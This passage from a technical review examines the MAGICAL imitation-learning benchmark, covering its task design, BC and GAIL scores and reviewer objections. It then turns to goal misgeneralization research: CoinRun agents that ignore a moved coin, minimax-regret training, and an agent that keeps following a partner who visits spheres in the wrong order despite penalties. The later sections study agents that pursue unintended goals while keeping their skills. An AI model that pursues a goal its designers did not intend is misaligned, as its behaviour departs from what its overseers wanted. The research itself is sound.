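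FixColour has a simpler score, which is 1 if the robot removes the mismatched block and leaves every other region as it was, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.3 over 100 episodes means the robot succeeded in 30 of them, while in MatchRegions the same average could come from 30 perfect episodes or 100 mediocre ones. But it is even harder to tell from FixColour's score why a robot failed, because it gets 0 whether it never moves, removes the wrong block, or removes the right block but bumps into another on the way.

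A robot can also succeed by luck under a binary score. With four regions, a robot that neatly pushes out a random block will score 0.25 on average. An evaluator should compare a low FixColour score with that figure before concluding that the agent has learned something about colour.

### Keeping the preferences unambiguous

A test in a changed setting is fair only if the demonstrations point to a right answer, which they don't in DERAIL's InitShift task. Toyer and colleagues make this their first requirement for MAGICAL, so a human observer should be able to infer the goal from a handful of demonstrations well enough to solve the test variants.

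MAGICAL uses starting arrangements intended to help rule out obvious misreadings of the demonstrations, such as thinking that colour matters when it doesn't. In ClusterShape, for instance, a demonstrator who puts blocks of different colours in the same cluster can't be sorting by colour.

They also limit what the test variants may change. In the MoveToCorner demonstrations, the block moves from the bottom right to the top left, so the demonstrator might want it in the top left corner or on the opposite side from where it started. If the block started at the top right, these two goals would require different movements, and a person who had watched all the demonstrations couldn't tell which was correct. MoveToCorner therefore has no Layout variant, and the block always starts near the bottom right. It has no CountPlus variant either, because with two blocks it would be unclear which one to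 move.

Toyer and colleagues leave out variants that would make a task impossible, or so easy that a robot could often pass by doing nothing. They also leave out variants that would have nothing to change, so MoveToRegion, which has no blocks, has no Shape variant. The CountPlus variant of MatchRegions changes only the number of blocks, because with a second goal region it would be unclear whether the robot should fill one or both. FindDupe always has at least one duplicate to find, and the clustering tasks always have at least one block of every colour and shape.

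These precautions make the tests fairer but narrower. When an owner's recordings are ambiguous, a sensible robot would ask what the owner meant. MAGICAL excludes such cases, and its agents have nobody to ask anyway. Another NeurIPS reviewer considered this the benchmark's biggest limitation, because it's unclear how to use MAGICAL for methods like DAgger that get further information from the demonstrator. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that imitation learning agents can't ask for clarification, which limits their ability to learn the right objective.

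The demonstrations still leave some ambiguity. MoveToCorner has a single block, which is the same colour in every demonstration, so the recordings fit a demonstrator who wants only blocks of that colour in the corner just as well as one who wants any block there. A person would probably dismiss the colour-specific reading because of general assumptions about colours and tasks, but nothing in the recordings rules it out. The blue cup example has the same ambiguity, though its alternative reading is plausible.

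An agent that passes every MAGICAL test must therefore make some assumptions of its own that resemble a person's. Toyer and colleagues expect agents to need more information about the demonstrator's goal than demonstrations of a single task provide. Demonstrations of the other tasks could provide some of it, for example by showing that blocks come in several colours and that people sometimes ignore colour.

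### Whether people can infer the goals

The claim that a person could infer each goal is central to the benchmark because it justifies attributing failures to the agent. The claim is plausible for every task in the table. For example, most adults who watched someone sort blocks by colour ten times would know how to sort a new set.

Toyer and colleagues report scores on the test variants only for algorithms, not for people. The top score of 1 is defined as what a perfect demonstrator would get, and people haven't been shown to reach it. The people who recorded the demonstrations also wrote the score functions, so even their own scores wouldn't show what an outsider could infer from the demonstrations. None of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked for a human comparison.

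The paper's only human evidence is a 1996 study by Barnat, Klein and Meltzoff, in which 14-month-old infants imitated actions with objects even after the objects' colour and shape or the room's appearance had changed. This supports the idea that people ignore irrelevant changes from an early age, as MoveToCorner requires. It is weaker support for MatchRegions or FindDupe, where a change of colour requires the agent to act differently.

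Researchers could fairly easily test whether the demonstrations make a task's goal clear to people. The software lets a person drive the robot with the arrow keys and close the gripper with the space bar, and the demonstrations are free to download. Volunteers could watch ten recordings of a task, without any explanation, and then play the test variants. If they pushed the wrong blocks, the demonstrations would be at fault, but if they scored close to 1, an ambiguous goal couldn't explain an agent's failure.

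Volunteers might also understand the goal and still score badly because they run out of time. Each task has the same time limit in every variant, so a CountPlus episode with more blocks than the demonstrations allows no extra time. Volunteers using a keyboard might not finish sorting the blocks within 40 seconds. Human scores would show how much of the gap between an agent's score and 1 is due to the time limit.

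## What MAGICAL found

Toyer and colleagues tested BC and GAIL on all eight MAGICAL tasks. Both methods kept most of their performance when objects were moved slightly or the physics changed, but lost much of it when objects were moved a long way or changed colour. The experiments date from 2020 and used small networks.

### The experiment

For each task, Toyer and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds. The seed also determined which 10 of the 25 demonstrations the agent received. Every method used the same five seeds and so learned from the same five sets of demonstrations. After each training run, the agent attempted each variant 100 times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

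The agents were convolutional networks, a standard type for processing images. GAIL's agents also practised for a million steps, but only in the demonstration variant. By default, training included image augmentation, which randomly shifted each image by up to 5% of its size, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, added some noise and slightly changed its colour, while keeping the demonstrated action the same. BC trained its policy on the altered images, but GAIL used them only for its classifier, because training became unstable when the policy used them too.

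Toyer and colleagues then changed one part of this set-up at a time. They turned off augmentation, used a fixed view of the whole workspace instead of a camera that follows the robot, or trained one network on all eight tasks. The table gives average scores across tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
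| BC, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

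With the default set-up, GAIL beat BC everywhere except on Colour. MatchRegions, where the robot has to push the blocks of the goal region's colour into it, shows the pattern in a single task:

| Variant of MatchRegions | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Jitter | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Dynamics | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Shape | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Layout | 0.07 | 0.21 |
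| CountPlus | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.14 |

GAIL almost solved the task in the setting where the demonstrations took place, and small shifts, different physics and new shapes hardly affected its score. New colours cut the score by two thirds, and a new layout cut it by more than three quarters. The CountPlus and All scores add little information, because the agents had already failed on Layout.

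### Comparing test scores with demonstration scores

A low test score can mean that the change hurt the agent or that the agent was never good at the task. Dividing the test score by the demonstration score helps to separate the two. Since some variants leave out tasks, both scores have to cover the same ones. If $A_v$ is the set of tasks that have variant $v$, and $S_{t,v}$ is the score on task $t$ in that variant, the share of performance an agent keeps is

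$$K_v = \frac{\sum_{t\in A_v} S_{t,v}}{\sum_{t\in A_v} S_{t,\text{demo}}}$$

Comparing variants on the same tasks can change the conclusion. When GAIL trained on all tasks together, new shapes had almost no effect on its average score, which was 0.28 both on Shape and in the demonstration variants of the same tasks. Its demonstration average over all tasks was 0.37, which would suggest that new shapes lowered the score by about a quarter, but that average includes MoveToRegion, where the agent scored a perfect 1.00. The Shape average leaves out MoveToRegion because that task has no blocks.

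Applied to Toyer and colleagues' scores for the individual tasks, the formula gives these results for the default set-up:

| Method | Jitter | Dynamics | Shape | Colour | Layout | CountPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 88% | 94% | 87% | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| GAIL | 95% | 96% | 87% | 38% | 33% | 15% |

The ratio isn't useful for tasks the agent could barely do in the first place. On ClusterColour, GAIL's score fell from 0.12 in the demonstration variant to 0.01 with new colours. It lost more than 90% of its score, but a drop from such a low start is little evidence about its preferences. BC's score on the same task rose from 0.16 to 0.17 under Jitter, which gives a ratio above 100%, but the increase is probably noise.

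Luck can also inflate the ratio. GAIL's score on FixColour fell from 0.99 to 0.25 with new colours. A score of 0.25 is no better than choosing one of four regions at random, so the agent may have kept none of its ability to find the mismatched block.

### Repeating the demonstrated movement

Toyer and colleagues also watched the agents and saw that, in some tasks, the agent made the same movement regardless of where it started or where the relevant objects were. On FixColour, it always drove forward in a similar arc. On MoveToCorner and FindDupe, it sometimes drove past the side of a block that had moved only slightly.

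This is similar to the movement rule in the cups example, and again the failure prevents us from seeing what the agent would have done next. A robot that misses every block in the Layout variant of MatchRegions scores near 0 whether it was trying to reach blocks of the region's colour, yellow blocks or no particular blocks. Layout scores are therefore good evidence that the agents relied on positions, but weak evidence about which preference they had learned.

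Toyer and colleagues describe the scores on Layout, CountPlus and All as near zero on every task except MoveToCorner and MoveToRegion. That is accurate for BC on MatchRegions and FindDupe, but it somewhat understates the results for GAIL, which scored 0.32 on the Layout variant of FixColour and 0.21 on that of MatchRegions. On MakeLine, both methods scored 0.20 on Layout, which is 61% of GAIL's score on the demonstration variant and 42% of BC's.

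### New colours and new shapes

When an object had a new colour, agents often froze or moved in the wrong direction. Freezing is a failure of skill, but moving in the wrong direction could be a failure of skill or the result of pursuing the wrong goal. Toyer and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred, so the Colour scores can't be separated into failures of skill and failures of goal.

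The tasks in which colour is irrelevant are more informative. In the Colour variant of ClusterShape, every block keeps its shape and starting place, so the demonstrated movements would still produce the right groups. But GAIL's score fell from 0.44 to 0.02, and BC's from 0.35 to 0.06. On MoveToRegion, where the robot only has to drive into the coloured rectangle, GAIL fell from 1.00 to 0.40. These agents had learned to respond to colour, although it didn't matter to the demonstrator. BC did better on MoveToCorner, where its score only fell from 0.98 to 0.96.

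Toyer and colleagues were surprised that changes in colour caused more trouble than changes in shape. Colour may matter more because a new colour changes every pixel of a block, while a new shape changes only some, and the blocks are small in a 96-pixel image.

The good results on Shape are also weaker evidence about preferences than they seem. Shape matters only in FindDupe and ClusterShape, so an agent that can't tell a star from a circle loses nothing on the other tasks. On ClusterShape, new shapes reduced both methods' scores to 0.01. GAIL scored 0.95 on FindDupe with new shapes, but it may not have compared shapes. A duplicate must also match the colour of the block in the region, and colours stay the same in this variant. If few blocks have the right colour, the correct one will often be where it was in the demonstrations, and a robot that always fetches the block from that place will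 then pass.

### What augmentation changed

Augmentation raised BC's average scores on every variant in the first table, including the demonstration variant. It helped BC generalise to Jitter, where BC kept 88% of its demonstration score with augmentation and 68% without. With or without augmentation, BC kept about a quarter of its demonstration score on Layout and about 60% on Colour.

The size of the alterations explains these results. Augmentation shifts the training images by about as much as Jitter moves the objects, so the agent practises on images very similar to the test. A shift of that size can't prepare it for a block on the other side of the workspace. The colour alteration rotates hues by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees on a colour wheel, which is far too little to turn a red block blue.

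Most of the benefit came from the shifts and rotations. When Toyer and colleagues removed those and kept the noise and colour changes, BC averaged 0.41 on Jitter and 0.33 on Colour, close to its scores with no augmentation. Shifts and rotations also raised BC's Colour score on FindDupe from 0.43 to 0.60, but lowered it on MoveToRegion from 0.73 to 0.60. Toyer and colleagues don't know why they sometimes help with colours, but suggest that they might encourage the network to detect edges and corners in a way that doesn't depend on a single colour channel.

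GAIL depended on augmentation much more. Without it, GAIL's score in the demonstration variant of MatchRegions fell from 0.94 to 0.44. A classifier trained on only ten recordings can probably learn to recognise those particular images, and its feedback then gives the policy little information about the task.

### Training on all eight tasks

Toyer and colleagues tested whether demonstrations of other tasks would help by training a single network on ten demonstrations of each task. Each task had its own last layer, and the tasks shared all the others.

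This helped in a few cases. BC's score on the demonstration variant of FixColour rose from 0.62 to 0.76, and its Jitter score from 0.45 to 0.61. But the extra tasks made colour transfer worse in several others:

| BC's score on Colour | Trained on one task | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| MatchRegions | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| FindDupe | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Toyer and colleagues suspect that the network used colour to tell the tasks apart. If one task's recordings contain a distinctive mix of colours, the network can use that mix as a shortcut to recognise the task, but the shortcut fails when the colours change. They also suggest that simply adding up the losses may be a poor way to use demonstrations of other tasks, and that the agent might learn more from these demonstrations by predicting how the world responds to actions.

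GAIL did much worse with shared training, falling from 0.94 to 0.19 on the demonstration variant of MatchRegions. Undertraining may be part of the reason. The researchers kept the batch size the same and split each batch evenly between the tasks, so each task got less training than it would have alone. Other tasks may still contain useful information about a demonstrator's preferences, even though this way of combining them failed.

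### The camera and the goal region

The largest trade-off between variants appeared when GAIL learned MoveToRegion with different cameras. These are the scores:

| Variant of MoveToRegion | Camera follows the robot | Fixed view |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layout | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Colour | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The separate Layout and Colour scores show that the two agents had learned different things. A conventional benchmark would have given both a perfect score, and an average of Layout and Colour would hardly separate them, at 0.56 for the agent with the following camera and 0.52 for the one with the fixed camera.

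Toyer and colleagues observed that agents whose camera followed them tended to turn until the region was in the middle of the image and then drive forward. This works wherever the region is, as long as the agent recognises it, which may be why new colours caused so much trouble. Agents with the fixed view often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner when the region had moved.

The fixed-view agent may have scored 0.95 on Colour because it had learned to drive to a particular place, and the region stays put in that variant. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the agent had understood that the region's colour doesn't matter, and it fits the score of 0.08 on Layout, where the region moves. The demonstrator wanted the robot to enter the region wherever it is and whatever its colour, and the scores on All suggest that neither agent had reliably learned that.

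The fixed view had a similar effect on GAIL in other tasks. On FindDupe, for instance, it raised the Colour score from 0.23 to 0.50 and lowered the Layout score from 0.10 to 0.00. With BC on MoveToRegion, it lowered Layout from 0.48 to 0.09 without improving Colour, so the gain in colour transfer depends on the method as well as the camera.

### Objections from the reviewers

One reviewer of Toyer and colleagues' paper argued that a new benchmark should rank algorithms in some sensible order, and that testing only BC and GAIL didn't show that this one did. The reviewer suggested adding apprenticeship learning and a version of GAIL that uses a different measure of the gap between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrator's.

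Toyer and colleagues told the NeurIPS reviewers that neither generalised better than GAIL in preliminary runs on three tasks. They added that most imitation algorithms aren't designed to generalise to new settings, so it's unclear in advance what a sensible order would be.

The published paper reports results for both methods on all eight tasks. The GAIL variant, WGAIL-GP, averaged 0.42 in the demonstration variants, 0.14 on Layout and 0.10 on Colour. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy whose behaviour matches the demonstrator's on average across a list of features, scored close to 0 on almost everything. Toyer and colleagues attribute this to the features, which came from a network that was trained only on the demonstrations and couldn't always reproduce images of other situations. They write that the method worked only on MoveToCorner, but in their results it scored 0.00 there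 and 0.51 on MoveToRegion, so they probably named the wrong task.

MAGICAL only partly answers the reviewer's objection. It separates BC from GAIL, but the order depends on the variant, with GAIL ahead on Layout and BC on Colour. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to diagnose failures. On the hardest variants, though, the scores are so low that they could hardly distinguish a slightly better method from a slightly worse one.

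The same reviewer objected to "a huge level of noise" in the results, which would make the benchmark resource-intensive to use. For example, GAIL averages 0.72 in the demonstration variants, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Toyer and colleagues replied that this figure combines all the tasks and mostly reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Their detailed results support this. GAIL's averages on the eight tasks range from 0.12 to 1.00 and have a standard deviation of 0.34, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.35. Within MatchRegions, the standard deviation across seeds is only 0.03.

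Scores on some individual tasks are still noisy. On MakeLine, GAIL scored 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Scores also depend on training time. In the preliminary runs, which used three seeds and half as many practice steps, GAIL scored 0.43 ± 0.37 on the demonstration variant of MoveToCorner, compared with 0.99 ± 0.01 in the full experiment. A researcher who cut training short to save money could easily mistake an undertrained agent for one that generalises badly. The full experiment takes a lot of computing time, since a GAIL run took about ten hours and one set-up needs 40 runs, although the researchers ran up to 16 at a time on one machine.

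Another reviewer thought the tasks were very artificial. The paper opens with a household robot that learns to feed its owner's pet salamander, and the reviewer doubted that a method that does well on MAGICAL would help such a robot. Toyer and colleagues answered that existing algorithms already fail many of the test variants, and that these must be solved before more ambitious tasks. This is a good defence of the benchmark as a source of failures to study, but it doesn't show that success with coloured blocks would carry over to household tasks, and the experiments don't test this.

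The first reviewer raised the paper's score after the reply, but still wanted a fuller account of how the benchmark distinguishes between algorithms.

### Later uses of MAGICAL

The most detailed later results come from Chen and colleagues, who tested whether imitation improves with representation learning, where a network first learns to extract useful information from images, for example by reconstructing them or predicting the next one. They pretrained networks in five such ways, then trained them by BC on three MAGICAL tasks. They used five demonstrations per task instead of ten, and for pretraining they added 150,000 steps of a robot acting at random in the demonstration variant. Toyer and Shah were among the researchers, so this isn't a fully independent check.

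Chen and colleagues concluded that representation learning adds little to well-tuned augmentation. Their main tables average each task's score over all its variants, but the full results in their appendix show that some scores changed greatly. The right-hand column below gives the range across the five kinds of pretraining.

| Task and variant | BC with augmentation | BC after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
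| MatchRegions, demonstration | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| MatchRegions, Colour | 0.53 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| MatchRegions, Layout | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| MatchRegions, average of all variants | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.42 |
| MoveToRegion, demonstration | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| MoveToRegion, Colour | 0.54 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| MoveToRegion, Layout | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| MoveToRegion, average of all variants | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

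On MatchRegions, pretraining improved colour transfer considerably, but losses on other variants, such as Dynamics and Shape, cancelled out the gain in the average. On MoveToRegion, pretraining almost eliminated the problem with new colours but made the agent worse at finding a region that had moved. GAIL showed the same trade-off with the fixed camera.

After pretraining, the agents kept at least 93% of their MatchRegions score when the colours changed. They may not have learned to match blocks to the region, though, since they scored only about 0.05 on Layout. If the simulator often gives the region and the original target blocks the same new colour, an agent can pass by pushing whichever blocks are in the old places. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to look only at episodes in which the target blocks were in different places from before.

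Pretraining GAIL in the same ways didn't improve its colour transfer on either task. Its Colour scores were 0.14 to 0.25 on MatchRegions, compared with 0.24 without pretraining, and 0.65 to 0.69 on MoveToRegion, compared with 0.67.

Several other papers use an offshoot called X-MAGICAL, which *XIRL* (2021) introduced. It has one task, sweeping three objects into a zone, and it varies the robot's body instead of the blocks. The four bodies are a gripper and sticks of three lengths. An algorithm can learn a reward from videos of some bodies and use it to train another, much as Fu and colleagues did with the disabled ant. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) also changes the environment between learning the reward and using it. *Learn what matters* (2022) reports that its method beat XIRL's on every pair of bodies tested, and *Reinforcement Learning from Passive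 Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) uses videos of the stick robots to help train the gripper. Because the goal is always the same, these experiments mainly test whether a known goal can be transferred to a new body. They don't show whether an agent can work out which colours or shapes matter to a demonstrator.

No results on MAGICAL appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* (2025) cites MAGICAL as evidence that imitation algorithms fail outside the demonstration setting, but runs its own experiments on surgery. Gavenski and Rodrigues built their own Labyrinth mazes in 2025 to get separate training and test settings. MAGICAL's scores therefore come from fairly small networks trained on five or ten demonstrations per task, and it is unknown how today's large pretrained robot models would do on the same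 tests.

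## CoinRun: telling a wrong goal from lost skill

Many of MAGICAL's agents never reached the right blocks, which left their goals unclear. A clearer test of an agent's goal requires an agent that keeps its skills when the setting changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found such agents in a simple video game.

A developer needs to know which kind of failure has occurred because each kind needs a different fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains this with a policy that plans ahead, using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to rate those results. Better predictions would probably reduce skill failures. But if the ratings are wrong, better predictions help the policy reach the wrong goal more reliably, so a developer who mistakes a goal failure for a lack of skill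 could make the failure worse.

### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite that OpenAI built to study how well agents generalise. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

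The 100,000 training levels vary a great deal, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same 10 points, and the reward doesn't favour either goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, goal failures became much less common. Doing so in more levels reduced them further.

The researchers counted a skill failure when an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and a goal failure when it missed the coin but reached the end. They counted skill failures on the training levels and goal failures on levels with a randomly placed coin, so the skill figure doesn't measure how often agents died or got stuck once the coin had moved. This probably matters little, because moving a coin doesn't make the obstacles any harder.

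### What carries over to imitation

Langosco and colleagues trained this agent on a reward, not on demonstrations, so their experiment did not test imitation learning. But demonstrations could leave the same ambiguity. If a person recorded a hundred games with the coin always at the end, the recordings would fit both goals, just as the ten recordings with blue cups fit both the colour rule and the shelf rule. An evaluator could move the coin and count the same outcomes however the agent was trained.

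An imitator is less likely than the CoinRun agent to have the skills the test relies on. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal failure, since agents without it tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. Their agent trained on 100,000 levels, whereas MAGICAL's agents got ten demonstrations, all starting from the same arrangement.

The other difference is that CoinRun's reward defines success in the test levels too, which recordings don't.

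Even a reward can leave the intended goal unclear. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so Langosco and colleagues call this a goal failure only if the designer wanted lines.

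### Scoring a run on two goals

The same method can be used on other tasks. The evaluator names the intended goal and a rival goal that fits the training equally well. They then choose a situation in which the two call for different behaviour, and score each run on both. For CoinRun, the possible results are:

| Coin | End of the level | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Not reached | The agent pursued the coin, or met it by chance |
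| Missed | Reached | Goal failure |
| Missed | Not reached | Skill failure, or a goal that the evaluator didn't consider |

Chance plays a large part in whether an agent gets the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, jumped right or moved down and right, in random order, got it in 55.50%.

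If $p$ is the agent's success rate and $b$ is the baseline's, the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved is

$$\frac{p-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.5913-0.5550}{1-0.5550} \approx 0.08$$

Even this 8% may not mean that the agent had learned to seek coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

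A fairer baseline would be an agent with the same skills that differs only in ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues come closer to this by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents had fewer goal failures than this baseline predicted, even when the coin had never moved in training, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

The evaluator should also check whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of each training level rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. This fits "go right" better than "go to the wall".

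### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise definition of the situations this method needs. Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ the rival and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ the return that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$ on level $\theta$. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the rival is also best for the true goal:

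$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the rival goal scores below the best possible on the true goal. If an owner sorts cups by colour and the rival goal is "always use the lower shelf", a white cup makes the kitchen a distinguishing level because the two rules put it on different shelves. Moving the blue cup 20 cm doesn't, because both rules still put it on the lower shelf.

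Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many distinguishing levels an agent needs in training. In their three maze games, they varied the share of these levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to avoid goal failure.

| Game | True goal | Rival goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
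|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese is off the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents did well on the true goal in non-distinguishing levels and on the rival goal in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. A low score on the true goal alone wouldn't have shown this. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so the necessary share probably depends on the task.

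This is because ordinary training maximises average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that follows the rival goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may therefore settle on that policy.

The same could happen with BC. Suppose one recording in a hundred shows a white cup going to the upper shelf. A policy that ignores colour and gives the lower shelf a probability of 99% has an average log loss of about 0.056 on the choice of shelf. Following the colour rule perfectly would reduce that loss to 0, which is a very small improvement.

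### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Training that keeps returning to high-regret levels will therefore show the agent more levels that distinguish the intended goal from its rival, even if nobody has identified the rival. In theory, a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case expected regret is also nearly optimal on any mix of the available levels.

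They compared methods that replay high-regret levels with ACCEL, which also edits those levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods avoided goal failure when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL was given the best possible return for each level, it performed well in all three games, even with only 0.001% distinguishing levels.

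In practice, a method would usually have to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. This worked badly in Keys and Chests because agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in levels with few chests, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. If training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent goal failure only if its edits could create some.

Goal failure also varied in degree. The researchers tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or better methods succeeded with the cheese in more positions. An evaluator who moved the cheese to only one new place could therefore get a misleading result.

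These methods assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels. An imitator has no such reward, so the demonstrator would have to show what they want in those levels. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly collect demonstrations in the environment where the learner's expected loss is greatest.

### A partner who leads the agent wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose behaviour is closer to imitation. It moves around a simulated world and earns a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert partner visits them in that order, and the agent learns to follow the partner.

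The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and collected penalties, even though it could observe its negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Either a wrong goal or lost skill can produce a low reward, but how closely the agent follows its partner distinguishes the two, because following a partner from sphere to sphere takes skill.

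DeepMind (2022) reports that its researchers didn't design this example, which came out of earlier work on cultural transmission. That makes it more convincing than a game built to produce the failure, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

This agent also learned from a reward, not from recorded demonstrations, though it learned to copy. In imitation learning, whether such copying is correct depends on whose preferences the agent should follow. If the agent's job were to do whatever its partner was doing, following the new partner would be correct. It was wrong here because the designers wanted a particular order. Similarly, a household robot that had learned to copy whoever was at the counter would copy a guest who put the cups on the wrong shelves.

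### Guessing the rival goal

The two-goal test depends on the evaluator correctly identifying the other goal the agent may have learned. This was easy in CoinRun because the researchers had deliberately put the coin at the end of the level. In ordinary recordings, many things stay the same by accident. Ten recordings of someone putting away a blue cup may also have the same lighting, background and empty space on the shelf.

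If the agent pursues a goal that the evaluator hasn't thought of, it may score badly on both the intended goal and the named rival, and so seem incompetent. If its goal agrees with the rival in every test, the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the agent is pursuing the rival. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour and consider it enough to show that a plausible rival exists. That is reasonable for demonstrating goal failure, but an evaluator who wants to predict an agent's behaviour needs to identify its goal more precisely.

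Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm called ACE to generate the rival goal. ACE compared training data with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information from those levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person can choose between them by looking at a typical image for each.

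After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent trained on the average of both candidates, without the human choice, got it in 65.42%. On the scale used above, these results are 36% and 22% of the possible improvement. The agents had practised in the changed setting, so this wasn't zero-shot transfer. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. Asking a person to choose still suits imitation learning, because the demonstrator knows what they wanted.

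Sometimes even the people who supplied the training data haven't settled what the model should do. The Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, about Shah and colleagues' paper, considers a language model that answers a question when it should perhaps have declined. The post suggests asking how the people who rated its training answers would have reacted to a polite refusal. If they would have preferred one, the model has the wrong goal. Otherwise, the ratings are at fault. An evaluator may have no record of what the raters would have said, and the post predicts that such cases will become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated.

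### A goal or a feature

One could also object that "the agent's goal is to go right" only restates that its policy doesn't respond to the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this objection. In its experiments, a CoinRun agent could ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came across the coin earlier in the level.

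Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The policy that received the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't seem to represent the coin at all.

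If so, the agent lacked one of the skills it needed, recognising a coin, and the counts separate goal failure from skill failure less cleanly than they seem to. Langosco and colleagues' comparison with an invisible coin suggests otherwise, since their agents missed the coin less often than expected from the baseline. The two results come from separately trained agents, so they don't necessarily conflict.

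Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a description of behaviour and avoid claims about what is inside the network. In their examples, a model must behave well in training but badly at test, visibly keep some of its capabilities, and do nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task other than the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues try to measure when that description is justified. They compare the probability of a run $\tau$ under two kinds of explanation, averaged over many versions of each. An "agent" mostly moves efficiently towards some goal, and a "device" follows a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. A policy has a goal failure if it earns little of the true reward and, on average,

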